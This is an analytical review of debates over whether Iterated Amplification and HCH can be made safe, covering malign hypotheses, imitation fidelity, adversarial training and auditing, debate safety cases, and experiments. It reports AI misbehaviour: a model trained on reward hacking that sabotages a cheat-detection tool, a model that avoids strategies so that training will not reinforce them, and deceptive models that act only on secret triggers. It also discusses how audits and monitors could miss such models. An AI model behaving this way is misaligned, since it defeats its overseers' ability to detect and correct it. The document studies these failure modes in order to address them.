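Treacherous hypotheses can also make the imitator ask too often. If each of them departs from the truth at a different moment, the imitator has to ask at every one of those moments. Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, sketched a method for yes-or-no questions and a demonstrator who always answers the same way. If all the malign hypotheses together start with weight m, and the truth with weight w, the number of times it asks is roughly

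log₂(1/m) + m/w

If m is one in a thousand and w is one in a million, that is about 1,010 questions, which is manageable. If m/w is 10^30, the number is unmanageable. Cohen expected malign hypotheses to cluster at the same few important moments, which would reduce the number of questions. The commenter who had raised the 100 bits replied that a competent malign hypothesis would avoid moments when others were sure to trigger a question.

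HCH makes the requirement stricter. If each call to the imitator multiplies the chance of disaster by 1 + x, then N calls can multiply it by (1 + x)^N. If x is 0.001, the factor is about 2.7 for a thousand calls but more than 10^400 for a million, which makes the bound useless. To keep the factor near 2.7, x has to be about 1/N. The commenter thought that the number of questions to the human must grow at least as fast as 1/x, so a tree with a billion calls might need a billion of them. He wondered whether a predictor could avoid this by learning from what the demonstrator would have done elsewhere in the tree. Cohen was a little sceptical that x could be much larger than 1/N.

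Someone objected that small departures could also accumulate from one distillation to the next. One of the paper's authors agreed that the bounds would grow, but thought they could be chained together. Another participant suggested treating amplification as a longer period of imitation and lowering α to make the imitator correspondingly more cautious. Making α ten times smaller makes the bound on asking a thousand times larger. After a few rounds, the demonstrator is also a person making many calls to a model, rather than a person alone, and the list of hypotheses has to include an exact description of that whole system.

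### The case that imitating people is safe

Cohen and Hutter also give a simpler argument that doesn't rely on a theorem. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would let everybody die if they did. An AI that did both would be a terrible imitation of a human and easy to distinguish from one. An advanced imitation learner will probably imitate humans well, so it will probably not cause human extinction.

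The argument is only that extinction is unlikely, which leaves room for a great deal of harm. But it sensibly puts the burden on anyone who predicts a catastrophe to explain why the training fails, since training pushes the model towards something harmless.

The premise about what humans have done is harder to apply to HCH because it rests on the record of people living ordinary lives, none of whom could consult a billion copies of themselves. One reader made a similar objection to the original argument. People may have refrained from taking over the world because they couldn't, and we have no evidence of what a person would do if they suddenly could. A perfect copy of HCH would do whatever HCH would do, so the defence of imitation depends here on whether HCH is safe, which is the first half of Saunders's split.

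The premise that the model imitates well also gets weaker with each round. In the first round, developers can compare A_0 with a real person, so a strange answer stands out as something no person would say. By the tenth, they can compare A_10 only with an overseer who used A_9. Nobody knows from experience what an uncorrupted overseer of that ability would have written, so a strange answer from A_10 may look brilliant.

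The same problem affects their reply to the AI researcher David Krueger. Krueger had suggested that "achieve X in the best possible way" is often simpler than "achieve X as a human would", so an imitator might learn the first from human examples and then pursue X by extreme means. Cohen and Hutter answered that no human has ever behaved optimally in that sense, so the data will show the difference. That is convincing when the data come from people working alone. But amplification is supposed to produce better answers every round, and the better they get, the harder they are to distinguish from those of an unrestrained optimiser.

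Cohen and Hutter's reply to another argument holds up better, but only in part. Yudkowsky had said that a model able to imitate a person making plans must itself be able to make plans. Cohen and Hutter agree, but point out that a model can work out a plan without carrying it out. It may compute which emails would bring about some result without sending any. This is true of every model in the tree. But an amplified system is designed to pass results on, so a plan that one call works out can reach H as an answer, and H may act on it.

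The defence covers only imitation. Cohen and Hutter consider agents that learn by reinforcement to plan over the long term dangerous, and want regulators to treat them differently from imitators. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) studied a common compromise, which rewards a model but penalises it for straying from an imitator. They concluded that the penalty isn't a reliable safeguard when the imitator is a Bayesian predictor, an idealised model that weighs up hypotheses. The case for imitation therefore doesn't extend to approval-based amplification, even if developers add such a penalty to keep the model close to human behaviour.

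### Imperfect copies of Bob

Hubinger and Yudkowsky argued about copying in a forum discussion. Their example was a man called Bob (not the hired worker in Saunders's picture), who is clever and wants the best for humanity. If we could simulate him at a million times his normal speed, he would have a million years to think about how to make AI safe while we waited one year. We can't simulate his brain, but perhaps we could train a model on what he says and does, and run that instead.

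Yudkowsky expected the world to end many years before anyone had a copy of Bob good enough to do whatever an army of Bobs could do, in the way Bob would do it. The copies we could make sooner would be imperfect, "and if they scale to do vast amounts of work, kill you". He said this to correct someone who had summarised his objection as a doubt that anyone could find a sufficiently trustworthy Bob. The same person then asked whether he meant that the greatest risk lay in the fidelity of the copying, even if the errors were random, and Yudkowsky said that was closer. He added that sufficiently complicated uses would eventually break even a faithful Bob, but he thought HCH would fail long before that.

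This repeats the squiggles objection and adds a claim about timing. Anyone who could copy a person that precisely could already build a very powerful AI, and Yudkowsky expected somebody to have built one by an easier route first. Even if that forecast were wrong, the copies that developers actually had would still need to be good enough.

Hubinger agreed with much of this. He wrote that a model trained to imitate Bob is "clearly not a safe model to amplify" if you know only that it behaves like him, and that it is probably not even safe to train. He expected such a model to be a mesa-optimiser with some objective that happened to produce behaviour like Bob's. He still thought that the ideal, an amplified Bob, would very likely be safe. He disagreed with Yudkowsky about whether developers could aim for a particular kind of model and get it.

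Even a model whose objective really was to imitate Bob might not be safe. It could take over other people's computers to get more computing power and imitate him better. Hubinger proposed looking for a model whose objective concerns only its own outputs, not the state of the world. If the objective is only for the next answer to match Bob's, the model gains nothing from the answer's effects. This requires the model's definition of its output to stay the same whatever else it learns, and Hubinger admitted that problems remained even then. He thought models of this kind were simple enough for training to find, but he had no reliable method for producing one.

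Another participant argued that an AI that imitates people working on alignment is at least as likely to succeed as they are, provided that it copies them correctly and does the same kind of work. Using HCH relaxes the second condition, and he expected it to be both less safe and less capable than imitating ordinary research. But HCH may be better in one respect. A model used to predict what Bob would write after a million years might predict that a hostile AI will have taken over by then, and output what that AI would write instead. HCH avoids this problem, which is one of Kosoy's concerns, because it uses a tree of people who each think briefly at the same time.

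### Training against bad behaviour

The obvious way to look for hidden faults is adversarial training, in which a person or another model searches for inputs that make the model misbehave, and developers train the model on those inputs. This works only if someone can produce the triggering inputs in advance. A deceptive model could, for instance, misbehave only when it receives a message with a valid digital signature from a company's chief executive. No adversary without the secret key could write that message, so the search would never find it.

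Hubinger's post *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* develops a suggestion by Christiano for such cases. The adversary only has to describe a kind of input, such as "any message with a valid signature from the chief executive". An overseer then examines the model's internals and estimates how likely it is to behave unacceptably on such inputs. Training penalises the model for the resulting risk. If such a message has a one in a hundred chance of arriving, and the overseer thinks the model would misbehave half the time, the estimated risk is 0.5%. Training can reduce that risk without anyone seeing the message.

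The post adopts Christiano's low bar for "acceptable" behaviour, in line with Saunders's view that only deliberate harm needs a worst-case guarantee. Misjudging the cost of a transit system would be acceptable, but deliberately sabotaging the system would not.

In the scheme that Hubinger describes, the overseer is Amplify(H, M), a human who inspects the model M with the help of M itself. A person working with many copies of the model should be able to find out any information that one copy has. In one version, the overseer inspects the model at the start of each round. In the other, the model trains continuously on two objectives, to imitate the overseer and to lower the overseer's estimate of the chance of catastrophe. If it is possible to imitate HCH in a way that overseers can recognise as safe, the second objective shouldn't change the answers that ideal training would reach.

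The overseer always has at least the capability shown in the answers the model learns to copy. But the model may become more capable than those answers show, because it has to do in one call what took the overseer many, and it may find better ways of doing so. Hubinger thinks some of this compression is necessary for the method to be practical. Even a stronger overseer may miss a plan hidden inside a network if hiding it is easier than finding it. And if training naturally produces networks that nobody can interpret, inspection might never clearly show that the model is safe.

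A commenter worried that the penalty could make things worse, because training can lower the overseer's estimate of the risk either by making the model safer or by making its bad behaviour harder to see. Hubinger agreed that this was one of the main concerns. He hoped to start early enough that the model never becomes deceptive. He thought that waiting to judge whether an arbitrary finished model is deceptive would be too late, so overseers should watch for the first sign that a model is no longer myopic.

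Overseers could also audit the reasoning behind a random sample of answers, much more thoroughly than they could audit every answer. If a thorough audit takes a thousand times as much work as producing an answer, auditing 1% of answers makes the total work eleven times as large. If the model can't predict which answers will be audited, it can't behave well only on those.

Suppose the model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 times, and auditors check 1% of its answers. A million answers will include about 100 harmful ones, and there is a 63% chance that auditors check at least one of them. That is useful if developers can tolerate the other harmful answers. If a single harmful answer is enough for a catastrophe, auditors will miss it 99% of the time. Audits during training could catch a problem before anyone acts on an answer, but a deceptive model would give no incriminating answers until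 training was over. Auditors would have to find its intention in its reasoning before it acted.

How well people can do this depends partly on how far ahead of them the models are. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* argues that people could still understand what models were doing by reading through their work directly, with some help from other models when the records got long. It predicts that this won't last once systems do things too complex for their overseers to follow, and those are the systems Iterated Amplification is meant for.

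### What experiments have found

In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found that a model can pass on a trait through data that seem unrelated to it. They instructed a language model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed everything except the numbers from its output, then trained a copy of the original model on the lists. The copy then named owls as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, up from 12% before.

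The same thing happened with worse traits. Another teacher had become broadly hostile after training on insecure computer code. The researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from its lists, but a student trained on the remaining numbers still gave harmful or hostile replies to nearly 10% of a set of neutral questions, while the original model gave none.

The effect mostly disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models. In Iterated Amplification, they could easily share one, since developers would probably start A_3 from the same base model as A_2 or continue training A_2. An overseer could then read every answer in the training data, find nothing wrong, and still pass on a hidden trait. The human offers some protection, because A_3 learns from what H writes after reading A_2's replies, not from the replies themselves, and H's wording may not transmit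 the trait. That protection is weaker if H copies long passages from the replies, or if a model stands in for H, as H′ did in the 2018 experiments.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic studied where a bad goal might come from. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks where those tricks worked. One trick was to end the program early so that the tests appeared to pass. At about the point when the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways nobody had trained it to. When asked to help write a tool for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the tool 12% of the time.

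Ordinary safety training on conversations made the model behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved when working alone on longer tasks. This would mislead an overseer who tested only conversations. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting worked much better. The model still cheated, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%, apparently because it no longer learned to connect cheating with being malicious.

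These results are more relevant to approval-based amplification, where a model can cheat to raise its score, than to imitation. A model trained to copy H's answers gains nothing by ending a program early unless H would do so. But H may consult a model that other developers have already trained with reinforcement learning, as many current language models have been. If that model has learned to cheat, its replies become part of the answers that the next model copies.

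The experiments show that distillation can transmit traits no reader would notice and that training on one narrow kind of cheating can affect other behaviour. But neither group trained a model to approximate HCH. No human split up questions, and no sequence of models each helped to oversee the next. To learn whether an amplified overseer would prevent either effect, researchers would have to plant such a trait in an early model, run several rounds with a person in the loop, and measure how much of it remained.

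## Can the two halves be settled separately, and which is harder?

In HCH, people get help from other people, but in training H gets help from the previous model, which may have learned mistakes. An argument that HCH is safe may therefore not apply to training unless it also covers trees in which some members give answers no careful person would give.

Suppose the instructions in HCH tell everyone to accept a cost estimate unless the helper expresses doubt. This rule is safe in HCH if people there admit when they are guessing. But in training, A_4 may have learned to state its guesses as confidently as its calculations, which would make the rule unsafe because H would approve a transit plan based on a guess.

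### Safer rules and faulty helpers

Voting shows how closely the halves depend on each other. Suppose H asks two subquestions per answer, any bad reply spoils the answer, and each round of training adds a copying error of one in a thousand. To make HCH safer, its designers tell H to ask each subquestion three times and take the majority. If the three replies go wrong independently, a majority is wrong with probability at most 3e², where e is the error rate of the model that H consults. The error rate of the next model is then at most

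0.001 + 6e²

which stays close to one in a thousand however many rounds there are. If the model makes the same mistake all three times, the vote achieves nothing. The limit is then 0.001 + 2e, which exceeds 1 for A_9, the tenth model.

Copies of a person might make mistakes independently, but a model that has learned a wrong answer will probably repeat it. How much the voting rule helps therefore depends on how the trained model fails, which is part of the fidelity half of the question.

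The rule also makes the tree much larger, because H now makes six calls per answer instead of two. With ten levels of consultation, the tree grows from 2,047 people to about 73 million. A model that has to match that tree in one call may run out of capacity sooner. Christiano also expected that phrasing subquestions carefully, as he advised, would require more people for the same performance.

The split is still useful for finding problems. If a hidden argument in a contract can corrupt HCH even when every member starts out careful, better distillation won't help. Researchers can also study each half alone, as Ought did by running experiments with people without training a model, and as Christiano and colleagues did by training models without involving people. But encouraging results on both halves wouldn't establish that Iterated Amplification is safe, because someone would still have to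 show that the people in the tree can cope with the particular faults that training leaves behind.

### Do the parts fit together?

In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Yudkowsky complained that Christiano's answers to his objections worked only one at a time, because each seemed to make some other difficulty worse. He could see no "consistent simultaneous setting of the variables where this whole scheme works".

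One variable is how long each person in the tree gets to think. Yudkowsky was fairly comfortable with people who live long enough to understand their own projects. But training needs many examples, and developers can't collect enough if each takes a person a month. So Christiano limited people to a day, which brings back the worry that they will carry out steps of something they don't understand. As Yudkowsky understood it, the real process would also start with agents less capable than an average person. He wasn't sure that people with an IQ of 90 who lived for one day would ever invent the wheel.

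The answer also depends on how exact the imitation has to be. Yudkowsky found perfect imitation exciting because it would solve the "X-and-only-X" problem. A test can confirm that a program solves a Rubik's Cube, but it can't easily confirm that the program does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory to send mobile phone signals. A perfect copy of an honest programmer wouldn't add that hidden behavior. But he thought that copying someone exactly is harder than outperforming them, just as imitating the Go master Shusaku well enough to fool a scholar is harder than beating him. An AI that could copy people perfectly would already be extremely powerful, and developers would have to trust it before they had a way to make such an AI trustworthy.

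If developers settle for an imperfect copy, the loss of safety depends on the kind of error. Yudkowsky thought that a copy exactly like Christiano but five IQ points lower would keep most of the protection. But a copy that people merely couldn't tell apart from Christiano would give no protection against harms that people can't detect.

The amount of human work required also matters. Christiano had once suggested training a million predictors and checking them against real people whenever they disagreed. Yudkowsky imagined a dishonest predictor that reserves a millionth of its probability for harmful messages, and so predicts the real messages very slightly worse than an honest predictor does. After a million checks, its weight relative to the honest one would fall only to about 37%, and after seven million to about one in 1,100. If each check takes a person a day, seven million checks would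 take more than 19,000 years of work.

Christiano thought a clever method could do this with a small, fixed number of checks for each bad predictor. He had become pessimistic about using large groups of predictors anyway, and more optimistic about looking inside models. He thought even a system 10 times slower than its rivals was almost hopeless, while his critic Yudkowsky would have accepted one 20 times slower.

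Christiano agreed with much of Yudkowsky's account of the difficulties, though he expected other approaches to run into them too. He mainly disagreed that his plan needed exact imitation, which he didn't expect to achieve. The copies could "mess up all over the place" as long as they never searched for something harmful. He proposed to ensure this with informed oversight, in which a more capable overseer examines a model's reasoning for hidden side effects, and with methods for finding any situation where the model would do something terrible.

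This makes the second half of Saunders's split easier in one way, because a model can be far less capable than HCH and still pass. But safety now comes mostly from oversight, and much less from resemblance to HCH. Christiano also didn't answer the complaint with one complete setting that fixes the people, their hours, the size of the tree, the permitted errors and the resources required. Without one, nobody can check whether the assumptions that make HCH safe are compatible with those that make it possible to copy.

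### What does it mean to preserve alignment?

Armstrong doubted that "preserving alignment" was a valid concept. He argued that nearly every system is aligned only for certain tasks and at certain levels of power. A spam filter, for example, is aligned as long as it can't influence which messages people send. Armstrong accepted that a round of training might keep a model aligned on its old tasks with its old powers. But Iterated Amplification is meant to give the next model harder tasks and often more power, and its safety under those conditions would have to be shown separately.

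Armstrong's objection also applies to splitting up tasks. Whether it is acceptable to kill a pigeon depends on whether it is one of thousands in a city or the last male passenger pigeon, and a helper that sees only a small part of the task may not know which it is. Armstrong thought each helper would need either the whole context, which defeats the purpose of splitting, or a full list of the trade-offs it might face, which is about as hard to produce as solving alignment.

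He also worried about H, the person in charge. H can't read everything and so depends on the models for summaries and predictions. The models could lead H to almost any decision without lying, by choosing what to emphasise. A shared bias would be enough to do this, even if the models didn't conspire.

One commenter replied that Armstrong had left out corrigibility, which each model is supposed to inherit and which may tolerate more errors than a full set of human values. The commenter added that this hope might prove false. Armstrong answered that he had repeatedly failed to make strong forms of corrigibility work, and that they wouldn't resolve the contradictions in what people want. Christiano saw many possible problems with his own use of corrigibility, but didn't see why inconsistent values would be one.

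Corrigibility helps with the pigeon, because a helper who knows that it lacks context can ask. It helps less with power, because asking first is little protection if the system controls something that needs a decision before anyone can reply. So anyone who claims that HCH is safe has to state what its answers will control, and developers need to check that claim again whenever a later model gets more power.

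### Passing safety from one model to the next

One alternative to Saunders's split is to argue by induction, without reference to HCH, that each model is safe because a safe overseer trained it. Developers would start with an overseer they trust, then show that amplification keeps it safe and that the amplified overseer can train a safe successor.

Commenters examined this argument under Zhu's FAQ, in the same discussion where Yudkowsky and Christiano had argued about squiggles. The argument relies on guarantees that the model performs well on average and that it never searches for ways to escape its user's control.

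A commenter thought the induction needed a third guarantee, that each overseer can detect when training has produced a successor that breaks the second guarantee. An overseer that never does anything incorrigible itself might still miss this failure in another model, and good average performance allows it to miss some cases.

Christiano answered that one of the overseer's tasks is to find an input on which the new model would behave malignly, so the guarantee of good performance already covers detection. The commenter replied that an overseer could be good at this for most models and still fail on the one it was training. Christiano would therefore make checking the current model about half of the overseer's work, so that an overseer that kept failing to find that model's faults would perform badly on average. He conceded that if there is no way to train a model and certify that it is benign,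 "then we are just screwed anyway".

The commenter also asked what would happen if the guarantee held at "most" steps of training. If "most" means 99% and training has more than a hundred steps, the guarantee doesn't rule out a malign model at one of them.

Another participant argued that the two guarantees wouldn't be enough even if they held. Together they amount to choosing a policy π, a rule for acting on what the model observes, that does well on

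V(π) = E[f(o, a)] − max c(o, π(o))

Here E[f(o, a)] is the average score for an action a after an observation o, and the second term is the worst catastrophe risk on any observation. The formula scores actions separately, but the value of an action often depends on the others. For example, one wrong character can crash a program, and a second then does no further damage. Christiano proposed leaving this to the overseer, who could score each action by what it adds, given what the model is likely to do elsewhere.

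Yudkowsky doubted that the chain could start. He didn't think a person with an IQ of 100 could build an aligned person with an IQ of 140, even in a thousand years. The first model would therefore have to be very capable already, and ordinary training would have to make it safe. He also doubted that small steps help when nobody knows how to get from the first to the last. For example, he saw no reason to expect a less corrupt government at the top if voters chose representatives they thought slightly cleverer than themselves, and those representatives chose others in the same way.

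The induction deals with faulty members better than Saunders's split does, because its overseer is always the actual person working with the actual model. But in each round, someone still has to settle both halves of the split by showing that amplification keeps the overseer safe and that training produces a successor that is also safe.

### Does dividing the problem make it harder?

In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, Alex Turner objects to plans that first find a perfect objective and then make a model care only about it. He compares this to creating a sociopath who cares only about making toasters, then arranging the world so that the only way to make toasters is to make diamonds. He argues that if you want diamonds, you should train something that cares about diamonds. A model that cares about its score will look for mistakes in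 the scoring, so the scorer and the model end up working against each other.

Turner compares a loss function to a chisel, which doesn't have to look like the statue. A trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs may start by rewarding it for lifting its front paws, although nobody wants that for its own sake. He also argues that people don't simply pursue whatever activates the reward system in their brains. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his friends is acting on values that past rewards helped to form, not seeking another reward. Turner takes this as evidence against the usual division of the problem, though only enough to roughly halve the odds that it is the right approach.

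Turner's criticism applies most directly to approval-based amplification, where the model learns to produce whatever its overseer rates highest. It applies less well to imitation, because developers who want to copy the HCH process don't have to make a model care about an HCH score. But his point about chisels still matters, because training on H's answers could produce a helpful model that differs from HCH in many ways. If developers could recognise such a model, they wouldn't need to show that it was close to HCH.

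Others in this debate are less attached to the division than its critics might suggest. In an interview that Turner quotes, Christiano said you generally can't point to one part of a system as outer alignment and another as inner alignment. He found the terms most useful for describing a two-step plan. Hubinger, who helped introduce the terms, later wrote that the "biggest mistake" in framing them was assuming that developers should start with an aligned loss function and then look for a model that optimises it.

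Turner didn't offer a finished replacement for the method he rejected. He wanted researchers to study how training shapes a model's values, but nobody can yet predict this well enough to base a safety argument on it.

### A similar split for debate

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem much as Saunders does, but goes further. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. This one concerns an AI that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for instance by faking results. Developers would train the AI with prover-estimator debate, in which one debater breaks a claim into parts and the other assigns probabilities to them.

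The ideal in this case is a process called M, which works through every possible argument and counterargument and has a simulated human judge decide every path. Like HCH, M would take far too much computation to run. Buhl and colleagues argue that a well-trained debater gives the answers that a slightly altered M would give, and that those answers are mostly true.

| Claim in the debate case | Matching part of Saunders's split | What is missing |
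|---|---|---|
| Training has led both debaters to play close to the best possible strategies | Approximation fidelity | A way to show that the models aren't avoiding strategies that would earn more reward |
| The system's answers are those of a slightly altered M | Approximation fidelity | A proof that holds for practical training methods |
| A slightly altered M gives true answers on most tasks | HCH safety | Evidence that human judges make few systematic errors, and that small changes don't alter the result |
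| The error rate stays low while the system is in use | None | A method that works when a few errors could be disastrous |
| That error rate can't lead to an unacceptable outcome | None | Evidence that errors can't combine into successful sabotage |

The third claim covers the problem of faulty members because it is about an M that already contains small errors. Saunders's first premise could be changed in the same way, to say that HCH stays safe when its members sometimes give the answers a trained model would. Buhl and colleagues call this property stability, and they don't yet know how to support it. HCH has no rule like the one in prover-estimator debate, where a question without a stable answer should get no answer. That rule would make the debate system less useful but not unsafe.

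The first claim depends on preventing exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying a strategy so that training won't reinforce it. For example, it might never use a certain argument so that people don't learn about it. One proposed test is to freeze one debater, keep training the other, and see whether the frozen one starts to lose. Buhl and colleagues call the lack of a reliable method a major gap.

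The last two claims have no counterpart in the split because Saunders asked about the system, not its use. In the debate case, the research AI works in an offline data centre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, then sends out a paper. Developers check the paper and reset the data centre. They keep training the model on its new work so that it doesn't drift far from how it behaved in training.

The safety argument then depends on how many bad actions sabotage would take. If the AI takes 10,000 actions in one period with an error rate of 0.1%, it will make about ten errors. That may be tolerable if sabotage takes at least fifty bad actions, even if every error is as harmful as it could be, but not if it takes only one. Buhl and colleagues accept that the case works only for low-stakes uses, and that copies of the AI might coordinate despite the resets.

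They also estimate how losses grow over time. If one decision can do damage of at most ρ, developers retrain the model every k decisions, and the trained system's basic error rate is ε′, the total loss after T decisions is of the order of

ρk√T + ρε′T

Retraining controls the first term, so a hundred times as many decisions cause only ten times the loss. The second term comes from mistakes that the debate game fails to correct. It grows in proportion to the number of decisions, so over a long enough period it will dominate. More frequent retraining can't make up for judges who keep rewarding the same wrong answer.

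Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can make a strong argument from this sketch with current techniques. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises work on alignment safety cases more generally for departing from practice in industries where failures can kill people. Engineers in those industries use safety cases to think about hazards throughout a system's life, while alignment researchers tend to produce them after development to justify using a system. The debate case covers training and use, but Buhl and colleagues start with a proposed method and work out what would make it safe, whereas an engineer might start with the ways the laboratory could be harmed.

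### Who thinks which part is hardest?

Hubinger thinks training is the hardest part. He thinks a well-instructed HCH would very likely be safe, but that a model that behaves like a trustworthy person may still be unsafe to amplify.

Yudkowsky expects trouble in both halves and thinks the copying will probably fail first. For him to take the plan seriously, imperfect copies of good people would have to stay good, and so would copies of groups of such copies. Those groups would have to be capable enough to prevent a disaster while still understanding what they were doing. Developers would also have to find an affordable way to get faithful copies out of powerful AI systems they couldn't trust before somebody else's AI ended the world. As things stood, he thought the plan would never start, fail because the imitators were too weak, or kill everyone because they were too strong.

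Wentworth thinks the main difficulty comes earlier, in splitting up hard problems at all. Wei Dai has doubts about both halves. He questions whether people who see only small pieces of a problem can stay corrigible, and he worries that training may find answers that exploit the overseer's flaws.

Christiano disagreed with Yudkowsky about amplification mainly over splitting up hard thinking, but the problems he considered potentially fatal were in training. He said he would be "largely convinced that I'm doomed" if someone showed that either informed oversight or reliable behaviour in the worst case was impossible. He called both hard but did not yet see a reason to be very pessimistic about either.

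In his exchange with Yudkowsky, Christiano gave odds of more than one in three that developers could keep improving their safety methods alongside their AI systems, at a small fraction of the cost. He put Yudkowsky's odds at less than one in ten. These odds concern something broader than HCH, and Christiano didn't think the difference explained their largest disagreements. He already considered it quite possible that safety would need continual, improvised work, and even if he had been certain of it, he would still have been far from MIRI's public position.

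These people are partly answering different questions. Someone who agrees with Wentworth will think HCH can't do the work that would make it worth copying. Among those who think it can, the training half looks harder to establish. Even Christiano needed tools for it that nobody had built, and a guarantee against deliberate harm has to cover inputs that developers never see. But nobody can run HCH at full size, so confidence in it comes mainly from arguments about people and experiments on very small trees.

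### Where the research went next

As their work continued, Christiano and Ought dropped several of the assumptions behind imitative amplification. They moved from imitation towards approval, partly because a model may be unable to copy an overseer who has become more capable than the model. Ought also turned from producing answers to checking them, because producing them took enormous trees, and later concentrated on forecasting and its research assistant, Elicit. None of these reasons shows that HCH is unsafe or that no model could approximate it.

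Christiano had formerly run OpenAI's language model alignment team and was working at the Alignment Research Center when Filan interviewed him for AXRP in 2021. He was also on Ought's board. He described an aligned AI as one that is trying to do what you want it to do. By this standard, an AI doesn't have to resemble HCH to be aligned.

Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, know of no state-of-the-art system trained through Iterated Amplification. They attribute this to the cost of having a person split up every task, and they expect the method to reach a limit when tasks become too complex for people to split. The cost may be lower than they suggest if a model can stand in for H, as H′ did in the 2018 experiments. But H was a simple program in those experiments, and real people would be much harder to predict.

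Dung and Mai compare seven alignment methods by checking each for seven weaknesses that might make it fail. In their table, Iterated Amplification has only two, its high cost and the risk that a model generalises dangerously from its training, while debate has at least five. But they write in the text that models trained by amplification may also be prone to deception and to colluding with one another, which would bring amplification's total to four.

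They also assume that amplification would teach a model its abilities without the usual pretraining on large amounts of text, and so avoid the bad traits that come from pretraining. Developers today would more likely start from a pretrained language model, which would remove that advantage. Dung and Mai still consider the method promising in theory. They think publicly funded projects might be better placed to pursue it than companies afraid of falling behind, but that researchers may first have to redesign it to depend less on people splitting up the work.
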